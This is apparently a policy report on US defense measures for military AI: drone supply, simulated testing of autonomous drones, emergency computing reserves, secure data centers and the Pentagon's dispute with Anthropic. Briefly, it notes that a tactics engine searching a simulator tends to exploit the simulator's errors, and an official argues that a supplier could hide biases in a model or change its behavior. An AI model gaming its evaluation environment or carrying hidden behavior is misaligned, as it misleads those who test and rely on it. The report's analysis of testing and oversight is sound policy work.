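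Schmidt therefore had a drone company when Superintelligence Strategy, which he co-wrote, advised states to secure their drone supplies and predicted large-scale production. That is good reason to check the advice more carefully, but the case for it doesn't depend on him. Congress restricted the military's use of Chinese drones in the act for fiscal 2020, more than five years before the strategy appeared, and the Commerce Department reached the same conclusion about foreign parts in its own investigation. The public rankings also give some protection against favoritism, since military operators test the drones against competing designs. Schmidt's interest matters more to the questions of how much the government should spend on drones and which kinds it should buy, because a drone maker stands to gain most from those choices.

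### The verdict on supply

The US government's measures match the strategy on drone supply. The government has ordered, funded and begun both the secure supply and the large-scale production that the strategy envisages. Its use of bans, tariffs and contests is consistent with the strategy, which leaves the means open. The match is only partial for robots. The strategy calls for the same security of supply for them, but the government's drone measures include little for robots beyond the meeting that the Plan recommends. Neither the drone order nor the purchasing program includes the confidence-building measures that the strategy pairs with autonomous drones.

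The match is weak evidence that the strategy influenced the government. Section 848, the Blue UAS List and the legal duty to list risky suppliers all existed before March 2025, and the drone order mostly extended them or set new deadlines. The contests and tariffs are newer, but they follow from years of concern in Congress and the Pentagon about Chinese drones.

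## A virtual proving ground for military AI

Some drones the Pentagon is buying can already fly the last stretch to a target by themselves, and later models will probably do more on their own. Before a military relies on such systems, it has to find out how often they fail and in what conditions. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended an AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground at the DoD for this purpose. A proving ground is normally an area of land or sea where the military tests weapons, and a virtual one would let it do much of that testing in simulation.

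The recommendation is one sentence long and specifies only one step, a study of the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. Geography matters even for a virtual proving ground because the simulators would need computing sites, secure rooms for classified work and links to physical ranges where testers could check the results. The White House did not describe the finished facility, so it is unclear what would count as completing it.

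### How simulated testing works

A simulated test of an autonomous drone typically has five steps:

1. Engineers build a model of the vehicle, including its weight, motors, battery, radio and cameras. They usually run the drone's real control software inside the model, so that they test the code that will later fly.
2. They model the setting: terrain, weather, buildings, civilians, and opponents who jam signals or disguise their vehicles.
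3. They run many missions and vary the conditions each time. They draw some scenarios at random, roughly in proportion to how often they expect them in reality, and make others deliberately hard.
4. They record every failure, such as a crash, a missed target or an attack on the wrong object, and look for the cause.
5. They fly some of the same missions with real drones and compare the results. If the two disagree, they correct the model and repeat the simulated runs.

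The main advantage of simulation is that computers can run thousands of missions at once without wearing out drones or endangering anyone. This matters most for finding rare but serious failures.

### Why rare failures take so many runs

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers conventionally use the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure.

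After 300 clean runs, then, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 clean runs. These would take just over four years at 20 flights a day on a live range, but a computer cluster running 1,000 ten-minute missions at a time would finish in five hours. The standard isn't excessive. If each of the 200,000 drones the Pentagon wants flew one mission, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about 20 attacks on the wrong target.

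Live contests fall far short of these numbers. In the final of the Pentagon's second drone contest, systems flew an average of about 81 sorties each. Even if a system made no serious errors in 81 sorties, testers could conclude only that its rate of serious errors was probably below about 3.7%.

However, the bound covers only failures that can occur in the simulator. Suppose low sun blinds the drone's camera in 1% of real missions, and the drone picks the wrong target in half of those. Its real error rate is then at least 0.5%, fifty times the rate the simulation seemed to rule out. If the engineers left glare out of the model, no number of simulated runs would reveal the problem.

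Live flights in randomly chosen conditions might miss it too, since 80 of them have only about a one-in-three chance of producing such an error. Five flights straight into a low sun would reveal it 97% of the time, but testers would first have to think of checking for glare. Live trials are therefore most useful in the conditions where testers trust the simulator least. The weakness is more dangerous in war, because an enemy who discovers it can attack out of the sun every time.

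*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a simulation's value depends entirely on its fidelity, and that under current technical and budget limits simulation cannot fully replace real-world trials. Schmidt and Guertin, who wrote the paper with the software engineer John Robert, both formerly directed the Pentagon's independent test office. Schmidt here is the computer scientist Douglas Schmidt, not the strategy's co-author. Given their former jobs, the two can be expected to favor more testing, but the arithmetic supports them on this point.

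A larger concern is that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can assess it. Under Replicator, an earlier drone program, it awarded some prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. Updates also change the system after delivery. Even 30,000 simulated runs without a failure are evidence only about the version tested, and a new release may have new faults. This is probably the best argument for a virtual proving ground, since testers could repeat the simulated runs overnight after each update, which would be impossible with four years of flights.

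Better simulators would not settle how much evidence is enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), another paper from the same symposium, finds that each service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial scenarios, with no joint standard. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would run a new evaluation and would not even have to review the Air Force's evidence. Sharing the data would also be difficult because the services label and store it differently. A shared proving ground would avoid much of this duplicated work only if the services also agreed on what evidence is sufficient.

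### The DARPA research program

This kind of testing measures a system's outputs without examining how it produces them. Engineers could also try to understand the system well enough to predict its failures. For example, if they could see that a target-recognition model relied mainly on shadows, they wouldn't need to run thousands of missions to expect trouble under cloudy skies.

The Plan recommends research toward this in a chapter separate from the one on defense. It proposes a technology program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, together with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover interpretability (the study of why a model produces a given output), control (keeping an AI system within set limits), and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to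 withstand inputs designed to fool it). The Plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

The White House justifies this research with unusual frankness, writing that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood and that their unpredictability can make them hard to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. A few pages later, in the defense chapter, it tells the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. These positions are compatible if the military starts with tasks where errors do little harm and waits for better evidence before using AI where errors could kill people. The Plan does not set out this sequence, though, and the research could take many years. In the meantime, the military would have to rely mostly on testing.

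### What the government has built so far

There is little public sign of a facility with the name used in the Plan. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reviewed the department's AI work for a House subcommittee in May 2026. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions the Plan when discussing faster contracts but does not mention the proving ground. This is only weak evidence that work has not begun, because the White House never assigned the task to Stanley's office and another part of the Pentagon could be doing the study.

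Congress has gone further than the Plan in one respect, by putting a similar measure into law. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop and maintain a "virtual sandbox environment for operational testing and development", according to DefenseScoop's *House Defense Modernization Caucus touts key reforms it helped secure*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* probably refers to the same measure when it lists a "digital test and evaluation environment", which it describes as a way to speed up program design and development. Such an environment is close to a virtual proving ground, although neither description limits it to AI and autonomous systems.

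The same act contains another "sandbox" that is easy to confuse with this one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that section 1534 sets up a task force to promote isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting live systems. Congress meant these environments for training and familiarization at least as much as for testing. An officer could use one to learn how to use a chatbot safely, but testers are unlikely to be able to use it to measure how often a drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

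Section 1533 is more relevant to the missing joint standard. It requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, by June 2027, and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and that developers release new frontier models many times a year. The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so they could miss a powerful system that a small unit uses for dangerous missions.

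Parts of a proving ground already exist. The Army's test command is gradually building a network that combines live, virtual and computer-generated forces, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC accelerating Multi-Domain Operations virtual testing capabilities*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has called for more open-air range space for unmanned systems and other new weapons, and for test capabilities that the whole department can share. Simulation adds to the need for good live data, which physical ranges can supply.

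### Ender's Foundry

Ender's Foundry, one of seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, looks most like a virtual proving ground. It is a simulation project that draws on data from live exercises, which could help engineers check a simulator against reality. But Stanley says the project is meant to improve how humans and machines work together and to develop new tactics.

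DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a program of the same name that implements Ender's Foundry by developing a "tactics engine," which combines live sensor data with detailed simulation to give commanders a range of strategies. DARPA published its call for proposals on May 15, 2026, with a deadline of July 9. The program lasts 24 months in two equal phases, according to FedOps, a site that tracks federal contracts, so it is unlikely to finish before the second half of 2028.

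Ender's Foundry as described does not serve as a proving ground, because a tactics engine searches for winning plans, while a test facility measures how often a particular system fails. Testers could perhaps use the engine to search for enemy tactics that defeat an American drone. However, the engine itself would need careful testing, because a program that searches a simulator for winning moves will tend to find moves that exploit the simulator's errors, such as a route that is safe only because the engineers forgot to include a radar. DARPA wants commanders to be able to validate the engine's suggestions, which may catch some of these errors.

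### Cuts to the independent test office

Secretary Hegseth was shrinking the office that oversees weapons testing while the White House was preparing its recommendation for a new test facility. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The services run most tests of their own weapons, and DOT&E checks whether the tests are realistic and reports the results to the secretary and Congress.

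On May 27, 2025, eight weeks before the Plan came out, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 posts. In the memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

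The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 45 authorized posts in January 2026, so the Pentagon had reversed a small part of the cut. The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. Some of this fall is harmless, since Breaking Defense reports that some programs were canceled or merged, while others were judged to no longer need oversight.

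GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in resisting cuts to their office, but GAO also found that the office had lost capacity. Staff also worried that the services might use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

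The cuts also disrupted access to test data, which a virtual proving ground would need because engineers cannot tell whether a simulator is accurate without records from live trials. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, managed the office's raw test data, and staff lost access for about two months when the reorganization interrupted its contract. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should develop its own data repository.

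By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable worry about future reports, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but a weak reason to withdraw old ones that anyone could have copied years ago. On August 17, the reports were still available on the same site through direct links, and the watchdog group POGO republished them.

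Simulation makes an independent judge more important in at least one way. Officials who want their own weapon to pass have little reason to look for errors in a simulator that makes it look good, and outsiders find such errors harder to notice than a missile that misses in front of them. This counts against an argument Hegseth's supporters could make, that a small office is enough if the services test well and simulation makes their tests cheaper. A Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027 could further weaken the independence of testing. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the commander of a proposed robotics command would become the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. If the same command also fielded these systems, it would be judging its own equipment.

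### The verdict on testing

The virtual proving ground is an addition to the Superintelligence Strategy, whose military section contains no testing measure. The paper's chapter on nonproliferation calls for mandatory government tests, but these concern safeguards against misuse, for example, whether a terrorist could get a model's help in building a weapon. A model could pass such a test and still perform badly in a drone or a command post.

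The addition nevertheless serves the strategy's aims well. Since the strategy does not require human approval for smaller engagements, their safety would depend largely on the machine's error rate, which only extensive testing can establish. Testing also supports adoption, because officers are more likely to use a system if they know when it fails. Thorough tests take time, which conflicts somewhat with the strategy's goal of quick results, but simulation reduces the delay.

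So far, the government has done more to recommend and legislate for virtual testing than to show that it works, and it has weakened the office best placed to check the results. Even a good proving ground could only partly test for a "flash war", one of the main risks described in the strategy. The danger comes from two countries' systems reacting to each other, and American testers would have to guess how the other side's software behaves.

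## Priority access to computing in an emergency

Testing drones in simulation takes a lot of computing power, and a military at war would need far more to retrain its AI models as the enemy changed tactics. Companies own most of the advanced AI chips in the United States. The White House's AI Action Plan recommends that the DoD seek agreements with cloud providers and other operators that would give it first claim on their computing power during a national emergency, so that the department is ready to make full use of that power in a major conflict. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on emerging technology, said this recommendation stands out in a defense chapter mostly about talent and procedures.

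### What an agreement must settle

The White House left the terms to whoever negotiates the agreements. The Pentagon and a provider would have to settle at least six of them:

- They need a trigger. "National emergency" is a loose one, because presidents declare emergencies often and can leave them in force for years. Trump declared one about energy on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A provider would probably want something narrower, such as a written request from the defense secretary during a war.
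- They must fix the share of the provider's chips that the military may claim, and decide whether it grows with the seriousness of the crisis.
- The provider needs notice, so that it can save its customers' work and move some of it to other sites.
- The price could include a fee in peacetime for keeping the promise open. The contract should also state who pays if an enemy destroys the site.
- The provider has to know whose work stops first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips, so a large claim would displace paying customers.
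- The site must have security clearance for the work the military wants to run there.

Clearance is probably the hardest of these. *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (Carroll, 2026) explains that current rules allow classified work only in dedicated, government-controlled environments. These are staffed only by US citizens and are typically on military bases. Commercial data centers have weaker physical security and may employ foreign nationals. The military could therefore have first claim on a huge number of chips but be unable to use most of them for classified work.

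### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider runs 1 million AI chips and promises the Pentagon 10% of them, or 100,000, within 72 hours. If customers are using 95% of the chips, only 50,000 are idle, and the provider must take the other 50,000 from customers.

If only 30,000 of the 100,000 promised chips were at sites cleared for classified data, the military would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to retrain a classified model that takes 30 million chip-hours. With all 100,000 chips, the job would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, if the work divided perfectly among them. Clearing the remaining sites in advance would therefore save about a month, but doubling the reserved share without clearing more sites would not make the job any faster.

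At $3 per chip-hour, renting the full reserve of 100,000 chips would cost $7.2 million a day, or $648 million for a 90-day emergency. Buying the chips at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion, not counting buildings and power, which is about as much as 18 months of rental. Renting is much cheaper for a short emergency, although this comparison leaves out any peacetime fee and the everyday use the military would get from chips it owned.

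The scale is realistic. Edwards (2026) reported in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* that Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia planned to deploy 2 million GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. Their plans for federal sites involve 100,000 GPUs.

### Compulsory orders and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. The act covers services as well as goods, and the Pentagon routinely attaches priority ratings to its contracts. The act also gives companies some protection from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delay.

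A compulsory order establishes who gets priority, but when it arrives the provider may have no cleared staff, no secure connection to military networks and no tested way to wipe secret data from its chips afterward. A voluntary agreement lets both sides make these preparations and rehearse the handover in peacetime. It also sets the price and the order in which customers lose service, which the two sides might otherwise have to argue about during a war. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers every few years, but a contract can stay in force if those powers lapse.

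The Civil Reserve Air Fleet shows how such an agreement can work. Airlines pledge aircraft to the military by contract, and in return they become eligible for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up the aircraft in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilization, and the airlines' own crews fly them. The stages define what triggers a call-up and what share of the pledged aircraft the military can take. The military has called up aircraft only three times, for the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan.

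Computing differs from air transport in two relevant ways. First, an ordinary airliner can carry soldiers with almost no modification, but a chip cannot lawfully process classified information in a building that isn't cleared for it. Second, an airliner doesn't carry civilian passengers while the military is using it, but a chip usually stays in a building full of civilian customers' data, so military use may put those customers at risk.

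Advocates of a computing reserve disagree about how to solve the clearance problem. Carroll, a Space Force major on a fellowship at CSET, would let commercial data centers run classified work in a defined emergency, with software controls instead of physical separation. She concedes that such controls are not foolproof but thinks the extra speed may be worth the risk. SCSP, the policy group Schmidt founded, has proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve, in which the government would secure and certify commercial sites in peacetime. SCSP's version looks more practical in the near term. Carroll says the government should fund research to make classified work on commercial systems possible, which suggests the software is not ready. But certifying sites costs more, and a provider would accept the disruption only for a good fee.

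### Whether the Pentagon has signed an agreement

It is unclear whether the Pentagon had signed a priority-access agreement by December 2026, because the terms could be secret or part of a larger contract. The best evidence that it had none in early 2026 is that Carroll was still urging the government in April to set up the contracts, and that the SCSP proposal also dates from 2026.

The Pentagon has plenty of ordinary access to computing, meaning it can buy what is available but has no priority when demand exceeds supply. Google announced that its contract with the department offers access to all its AI infrastructure in the continental United States. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon expanded its work with eight companies on classified networks in May 2026. The Pentagon's next large cloud contract would be an obvious place for a clause giving it priority in an emergency. Wakeman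 (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, reported in August that the department wanted to open its $9 billion cloud program to companies beyond the current four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle).

The idea is older than both the Plan and the Superintelligence Strategy. In 2021 the federal National Science and Technology Council published *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a blueprint for a shared reserve. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology news site, the blueprint covers emergencies such as earthquakes, wildfires and pandemics, and compares the reserve to the air fleet and the Merchant Marine. NITRD lists the DoD and the Army among the effort's members and "pre-approved access protocols" among its goals. The members produced a report on a tabletop exercise in December 2024. The White House could have built on this work,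 but the Plan's recommendation does not mention it.

Priority access adds to the Superintelligence Strategy, which does not propose giving the military an emergency claim on chips that companies already own. The paper describes AI chips as the currency of economic power and expects a state's strength to depend on how many it has, as well as on how capable its AI systems are. It recommends making more chips domestically so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. Priority access would work well alongside this measure, because a war over Taiwan could stop deliveries of new chips just when the Pentagon needed more. Until domestic factories caught up, the Pentagon could get more only by taking a larger share of the chips already in the country.

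### Attacks on data centers in the 2026 war

The war with Iran provided the first real evidence of what can happen to commercial data centers that may serve a military. On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon confirmed the damage and warned of a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payment and food-delivery services in the region failed. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

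By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to strike. On July 21, Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site again and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence.

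In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what the backup system was designed to survive. A priority-access agreement that reserved chips in only one region could fail in the same way.

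### Whether military use makes a site a target

The law of armed conflict gives some support to the worry that sharing commercial sites with the military makes them targets. According to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from Just Security, an attacker may lawfully target a data center if the site contributes effectively to military action, through its current or planned use, and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A contract between the company and the military is not enough by itself. A site would therefore probably stay protected while a priority-access agreement was dormant, but it could lose that protection once the Pentagon activated the agreement and moved its work there.

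Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must consider the civilian servers in a building that also houses military computing. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target and that the attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still count that loss and try to limit it. The Pentagon's own interpretation would therefore leave American civilian servers with little protection if they shared a building with its work.

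Sharing data centers also makes a limited strike harder to aim. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or where they host each client's data, and that they can move work between sites. An attacker who wanted to disable only military computing might therefore hit several buildings or the wrong one. MAIM, the strategy's deterrence idea, relies on the threat that a rival would act to stop a dangerous AI project, and that rival would have the same difficulty. If the project shared a site with military operations, the US government could mistake a strike on the project for the start of a wider war.

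One reply is that large AI sites are targets already. RUSI judges that Iran very probably didn't know whether the US or Israeli military used the sites it hit in March. Iran also had other reasons to attack them. The strikes scared investors away from the Gulf states, hurt American technology companies and disrupted daily life. Murphy suggests in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that Iran may have hit the sites simply because they were easy targets, since they were large, fragile and had no air defenses of their own.

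This reply is fairly convincing for an enemy like Iran, which was already striking airports and hotels, but weaker for a rival that wants to keep a conflict limited. Such a rival might spare a purely commercial site to avoid killing civilians and provoking retaliation, but it would have much less reason to spare one that was running American military operations. Iran's explanation for the July strike also shows that an attacker can cite military contracts as a justification, whether or not they were its real motive. Sharing probably adds a moderate risk to sites that are already exposed, and the added risk is greatest in the kind of limited crisis that the Superintelligence Strategy is meant to keep from escalating.

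The Pentagon could reduce this risk through the terms of its agreements. The law already requires states to take practicable steps to separate military activity from civilians, and Just Security gives the example of Amazon's self-contained modular data centers for the DoD. In the illustrative example, the provider could supply 100,000 chips by giving the military a tenth of every building or by moving all other customers out of a few buildings. The second option would keep those customers much safer, but an enemy who identified the military's buildings could destroy the whole reserve with a few missiles.

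Providers will also want protection against losses. CNN reports that data center insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not cover certain risks. Owners can also do little to harden an ordinary data center against bombs. Unless the government promised to cover war damage, a company that gave the military access might be unable to insure its site during the emergency the agreement was meant for.

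### High-security data centers

Another way to keep military and civilian work apart is to build data centers only for secret work, which the Plan covers in a short chapter. The White House expects agencies to use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, and writes that the data centers involved must withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The Plan recommends that the DoD, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute lead work on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It also recommends that agencies adopt more classified computing.

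The government has made more visible progress on classified computing than on standards. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion, about 2% of its proposed $1.45 trillion budget, for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centers and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened buildings at several sites, all accredited for highly sensitive intelligence. When DefenseScoop asked about the purpose, an official cited the Plan. The Pentagon also plans data centers on the bases of several military branches, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. Companies are adding classified capacity too. In June 2026 Amazon launched a cloud service for businesses that handle secret work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified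 workloads*).

Carroll objects to stockpiling chips in classified data centers because they could sit idle between crises, and because buying them would raise prices when chips are already scarce. The first objection is weaker now that the Pentagon uses AI every day and could run routine work on its own chips in peacetime. The effect on prices is a more serious problem, but a priority-access agreement doesn't increase the supply of chips either, and only postpones the competition with commercial users until an emergency.

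Progress on the standards is harder to judge. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. It recommends developing one in phases, starting with a baseline of current best practice, which would let builders begin construction before the full standard is ready. Having the baseline early matters because the Pentagon wants to construct several sites at once, and designing security into a building is usually cheaper than adding it later.

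The Plan's secure data centers partly match the Superintelligence Strategy, since both documents aim to protect the most advanced AI systems from theft. The Superintelligence Strategy says states should secure model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could copy to run it elsewhere. It focuses mainly on rogue actors, while the White House sets a much higher standard by requiring protection against the strongest states. Meeting that standard would normally stop weaker thieves as well.

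The Plan's chapter leaves out the strategy's advice to build large data centers far from cities and open them to some inspection. A data center on a military base is kept free of civilian servers, but the base may be close to a city. Inspection is harder to arrange, because a government will not let foreign inspectors into rooms that hold its top intelligence. Rivals might still be able to estimate a site's power use from outside, which would give them a rough upper limit on its computing capacity but would not show what the computing was for.

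## Defense contracts with the frontier AI companies

The Pentagon needs good AI models to run in its data centers, and a few private companies make the best ones. On July 14, 2025, nine days before the White House published the AI Action Plan, the Pentagon announced contracts with four of these companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Commercial AI has since spread widely through the department. The Pentagon has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the limits the company set on military use of its model, Claude.

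### The four awards

Each award has a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million under all four. That is less than 3% of the $29.5 billion it later requested for its own data centers and supercomputers. The awards are meant to develop AI agents for workflows in a variety of mission areas, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. In a supply unit, for example, an agent might read maintenance reports, check which spare parts are in stock and draft an order for an officer to sign.

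The Pentagon signed at least the Anthropic and OpenAI awards as "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. These agreements let it move quickly and often let it follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, when it signed with OpenAI in June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. It does not appear to have published its total spending on the four companies since.

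### GenAI.mil

Far more people use the companies' models through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for unclassified work. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and about 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million users by mid-June 2026 (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In one week in September, more than 2 million people used it (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is roughly two thirds of the about 3 million military and civilian workers who have access.

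Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives the same number without the word "daily". Hale's version is more plausible, because Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that the Pentagon had only about half a million "power users" in September.

Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum chose how much people use AI as the measure of adoption, and by that measure this is fast. It is weaker evidence of military strength. For example, Pentagon officials have promoted using AI to write reports to Congress, which saves staff time but doesn't reorganize how units fight.

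GenAI.mil has been slower to add new suppliers than new users. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the portal, but staff could not use it there until August 31, when xAI's Grok was also added. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait to months of security testing. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models may be more realistic for updates from suppliers the Pentagon has already approved.

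### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of it. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic later supplied them with a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than its commercial customers get. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

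In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, while they were still negotiating, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

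Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the act would treat it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

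At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. The war with Iran began the next day.

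Negotiations had not quite ended when Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4. That day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close here". The same week, the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said that Anthropic based the restriction on what it knew about its models' failures, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

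The company argued that obeying existing law does not protect people enough from surveillance, because lawmakers wrote the rules before AI could do the work. For example, a government agency can often buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Few agencies have enough analysts to turn these records into a profile of every resident of a city, but an AI system could do it cheaply. Each purchase might be legal even though Congress never considered the combined result.

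Anthropic also stressed that it was asking for little. Its terms permitted nearly all military work, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two restrictions.

The argument about surveillance is the strongest of these, because the Pentagon cannot fix a gap in privacy law by testing Claude. It can test for itself whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon, and might reasonably trust its own results over a supplier's opinion. But Anthropic's argument is also a reason for Congress to update the law, which would be much better than relying on a contract with one company.

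### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth and Michael argued that decisions about military operations belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. They argued that the law already limits what those officials may do, and that a company that adds its own limits gains influence over war without being accountable for the outcome. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says that a company may refuse to do business with the military but cannot both embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

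The Pentagon also had practical concerns. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. That could be unworkable for a commander with minutes to act. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

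Finally, Michael argued that the Pentagon could not trust Claude itself. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers, so a hostile supplier could hide biases in it or change its behavior. Buying from another supplier would not entirely remove this risk, because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military.

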